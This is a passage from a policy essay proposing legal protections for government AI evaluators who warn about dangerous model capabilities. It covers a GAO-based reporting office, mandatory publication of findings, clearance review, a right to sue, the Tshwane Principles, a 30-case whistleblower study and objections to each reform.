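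One reform that combines the two ideas with lessons from the earlier cases would be an office outside Commerce whose staff have the right clearances and must respond to an evaluator's warning within 72 hours. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a plausible home because it answers to Congress, not the president. It could not order a company to wait, since the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. But it could tell the commerce secretary and the relevant committees that it had found the warning credible, and the law could then require the secretary to reply in writing within 48 hours. The whole process would take about five days from the evaluator's report.

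The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard stalled for months at a step with no time limit, which shows why a deadline matters. But in the Ukraine case, the acting director missed a seven-day limit. The office should therefore send the report to the committees automatically if an official misses the deadline. Congress would also have to protect disclosures to this office no matter which agency classified the finding. Otherwise, an evaluator who ran the NSA's benchmark would be no better off.

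### Publishing a summary or explaining the refusal

Evaluators would have less reason to approach a newspaper if their agency had to publish serious findings. The Federation of American Scientists argues in general terms that nobody should accept high-stakes AI results entirely on "institutional faith". One could infer a more specific duty to publish from the June 2026 instruction to CAISI and the unpublished NIST study of attacks on AI safeguards.

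Under such a duty, whenever a model crossed a set danger threshold, the agency would have to publish a short summary naming the model, describing the ability and stating whether the safeguards held. The summary would omit the prompts, transcripts and attack code. If officials thought even this summary too dangerous to publish, one of them would have to sign a certificate for Congress giving the reasons and the date the secrecy would end.

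The White House could still have told CAISI to stop publishing, but someone would have had to justify withholding each finding. NIST officials would have had to tell Congress why they were holding back the 2024 study, which would have been awkward if the reason was political.

MacLean's case is a useful test of the exception. In July 2003 the government expected a hijacking, so it could hardly have announced that air marshals would be missing from overnight flights. A certificate to Congress would have been the right choice, and the members who criticised the cancellations after the news story might have criticised them before it was published.

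An unreleased model raises a similar problem, since spies could learn from a public summary which company to steal from. The agency should normally publish when the developer releases the model or fixes the weakness, whichever comes first, so the summary would not itself stop a dangerous release. Officials might also sign certificates out of habit, as NSA staff did when they marked a congratulatory email secret in Drake's case. An end date would limit this, because officials would have to write a new justification to keep the finding secret.

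### Independent review of clearances

None of these reforms would help evaluators much if their agencies could still suspend their clearances. One answer is court review, which advocates requested in 2023. Britain and Canada allow a more limited check by outside bodies that only make recommendations. In Britain, most civil servants who lose a clearance can appeal to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel. In Canada, the watchdog that reviews national security work can examine a dismissal based on a denied clearance.

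An American reviewer could decide only whether the agency would have suspended the clearance if the employee had said nothing. If it would not have, the reviewer could award pay and require a new decision by different officials, but could not order the agency to share secrets with anyone. This would answer much of the constitutional objection that the president must decide whom to trust. It would still be difficult to separate the agency's motive from the merits of the suspension, a problem the judges raised in *Shiba*.

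A review would have helped Gayl in 2010, when the Marine Corps suspended his clearance over a thumb drive that his lawyers said he never had. The reviewer could have asked to see the drive. He would probably have lost a review in 2021, because he had written for a Chinese state newspaper. Bunnatine Greenhouse would have needed a broader rule, because the Army Corps of Engineers first took away the duties that required her clearance.

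### Access to a court

Federal employees also need another place to take their cases when the MSPB has too few members to decide them. Grassley's bill offers a model, under which an AI company's employee would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court, before a jury, if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. A successful employee could get double back pay. In 2022 the House passed a bill that would have let federal whistleblowers seek a jury trial after a delay, but the Senate did not pass it.

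Judging from the dates, the 180-day rule would probably have helped Bright and Covington more than MacLean. Bright complained in May 2020 and could have sued in early November, instead of depending on a board that had no members until 2022. The department might then have settled sooner. Covington could have gone to court in 2015, about eight years before the board ruled on her disclosure. MacLean would have gained less because much of his nine-year case was spent in the courts anyway.

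A right to sue would also let evaluators avoid relying on a board whose members the president can dismiss. But it would not help someone who had lost a clearance unless Congress also changed the rule in *Egan*, which binds courts as well as the board. NSA evaluators currently have no right to sue, so Congress would have to create one.

### The Tshwane Principles and a conditional defence

The hardest reform to design is a defence for people who disclose classified information to the public. The most detailed international proposal is the Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information (the Tshwane Principles), which 22 organisations and academic centres published in June 2013. The principles do not bind any government, although the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe supported them later that year.

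The first reform is that governments should publish the information people need to understand an imminent threat to public health or safety, or to protect themselves from it, including when a private company caused the threat. The water-utility finding fits that description fairly well.

The principles also list the kinds of wrongdoing that public employees should be able to disclose, including dangers to public health and safety. The employee's motive is irrelevant unless the disclosure was knowingly untrue. Employees should normally report first internally or to an independent oversight body. They can go to the public if that body fails to act properly within a reasonable period set by law, if reporting would probably lead to retaliation or to evidence being hidden, if no suitable body exists, or if there is a serious and imminent risk to people's lives or health. In all these cases, they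 may reveal only what is reasonably necessary and must reasonably believe that the public benefit outweighs the harm.

An employee who does not meet these conditions should still be able to argue in court that the public interest in the information outweighed the interest in secrecy. The court would consider how much they revealed, how much harm the disclosure risked and whether they tried the official channels. This defence would be broader than Canada's, which requires a crime by an official, and would resemble the British Law Commission's proposal.

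A stricter American version can be inferred from the cases. It would cover serious dangers as well as crimes, but only if the evaluator had already gone to the outside recipient and the deadline had passed. The evaluator could disclose the conclusion but no methods. Few of the people in the earlier cases would have qualified:

| Person | Likely result under the stricter version |
|---|---|
| Thomas Drake | Little help: he reported waste, and prosecutors charged him with keeping documents, not disclosing them |
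| Reality Winner | No defence: she sent a whole classified report to a news outlet |
| David Shayler | Probably no defence: he had other official routes |
| David McBride | No defence: he reported internally first, but then handed over a large file of secret documents |
| Constantin Bucur | Uncertain: he approached the oversight committee, but released recordings of calls |

Even such a narrow defence would help, mainly for evaluators who have not yet acted, because they would know exactly which steps to take and what to leave out. It would also give officials a reason to answer before the deadline.

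### A study of thirty whistleblowers

Evidence on what usually happens to whistleblowers is thin. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, including those of Bright and Winner. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and 43% involved governments. The researchers spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and the aftermath.

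Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, where the upper figure includes every case in which the record was unclear. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least 13% received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% but helped the careers of 17% to 30%.

These figures do not give the odds for an AI evaluator. The lists contain well-known people whose warnings had some success, so the sample misses people whom everyone ignored. Retaliation also makes a case more newsworthy, which could push the rate up. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American. Even a perfectly representative sample of 30 cases would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

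The study is more useful on how people choose whom to report to. Half of the whistleblowers went outside their organisation with their first report, but at least 83% had done so by their last. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. Other research on whistleblowers has found the same shift from internal to external reporting. These findings support the case for an office that people trust to respond, although the study cannot show that such an office would have kept any of these reports out of the newspapers.

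Beri and Baker also recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting fine, as American financial regulators do. That seems a poor fit for government evaluators, because the government already pays them to find dangers, releasing a dangerous model may not lead to any fine, and a reward would make their warnings easier to dismiss.

### Helping attackers

LawAI warns that a whistleblower law could endanger the public if it protected disclosures that helped criminals or foreign powers copy a model's dangerous abilities. Even a finding disclosed without details shows attackers that getting past the model's safeguards is worth the effort, and nobody can take the information back if the evaluator misjudged the risk.

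The outside recipient and recorded dissent meet this objection best because they keep the finding secret. A published summary meets it only partly, which is why the timing and the certificate matter. The public-interest defence does not meet it well, because a court can examine the harm only after the disclosure, and the defence might encourage people to disclose when they overestimate their chances of using it successfully. Gitau and colleagues want Grassley's bill to protect some public disclosures about imminent dangers, but not disclosures of classified information. This position is more cautious than that of the Tshwane Principles, and probably easier to defend for findings about hacking.

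### Losing the developers' cooperation

The strongest argument against protecting press disclosures under a voluntary system is that one justified disclosure could make the public less safe overall. If a leak wrecked a launch and other developers stopped supplying unreleased models, the government would miss dangers that it now finds.

This objection is weaker against confidential reports. LawAI suggests that a formal channel could reassure companies about their trade secrets, especially if it were the only protected channel. Developers have kept supplying models to CAISI even though the WPA already protects some warnings to the press, but they might react differently after an actual leak.

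The SAFE AI Act would solve most of the problem by making government testing compulsory. Until a law like it takes effect, Congress could reasonably start with the confidential reforms and postpone the duty to publish.

### False alarms

Evaluators can misjudge how well a test run with the safeguards off, or on a simulated water plant, predicts what customers could do. A mistaken warning could cost a developer millions and make officials slower to believe the next one. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that Grassley's bill probably would not protect reports of highly speculative harms. That limit seems sensible for government staff as well.

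Beri and Baker argue that a system can tolerate many false reports as long as few of them succeed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips and complaints in its 2024 financial year and made awards to only 47 whistleblowers, though many of the other tips may have been true but not useful. An office for government evaluators would get far fewer reports, because few people do this work, so it could rerun a test before alerting anyone. A technical panel like the NRC's would provide the same protection against false alarms at an earlier stage. A right to sue or an independent clearance review adds little risk of false alarms, because both concern punishment and don't affect the release date.

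If the "appropriately respond" wording were dropped from Grassley's bill, as proposed, an employee could report a danger that the company had already handled well. This drawback is small for a confidential report, because the recipient can ask the company how it responded.

### Disclosures for political ends

An evaluator who opposes the administration, or who thinks all frontier development should stop, might release a frightening result just before a vote. Voters did not choose CAISI's staff, and officials who answer to elected leaders are supposed to decide which risks justify a delay. Even an honest evaluator could more readily notice dangers in the products of a company they dislike.

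Beri and Baker found apparent moral motives in at least 87% of their cases and grudges in at least 33%, which means many people had both. A test of motive would therefore exclude many accurate warnings. The inspector general in the Ukraine case took a better approach, noting signs of possible political bias and then checking whether the complaint was credible. The outside recipient could do the same. Because the recipient could only demand an answer, elected leaders and their appointees would still decide on the release.

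The duty to publish would do the most to limit selective disclosure by both officials and evaluators, because it would apply to every model that crossed the threshold, whichever company made it. It would work only if someone outside the agency could check that officials were applying the threshold evenly. But under the June 2026 executive order, the threshold for dangerous hacking ability is classified.
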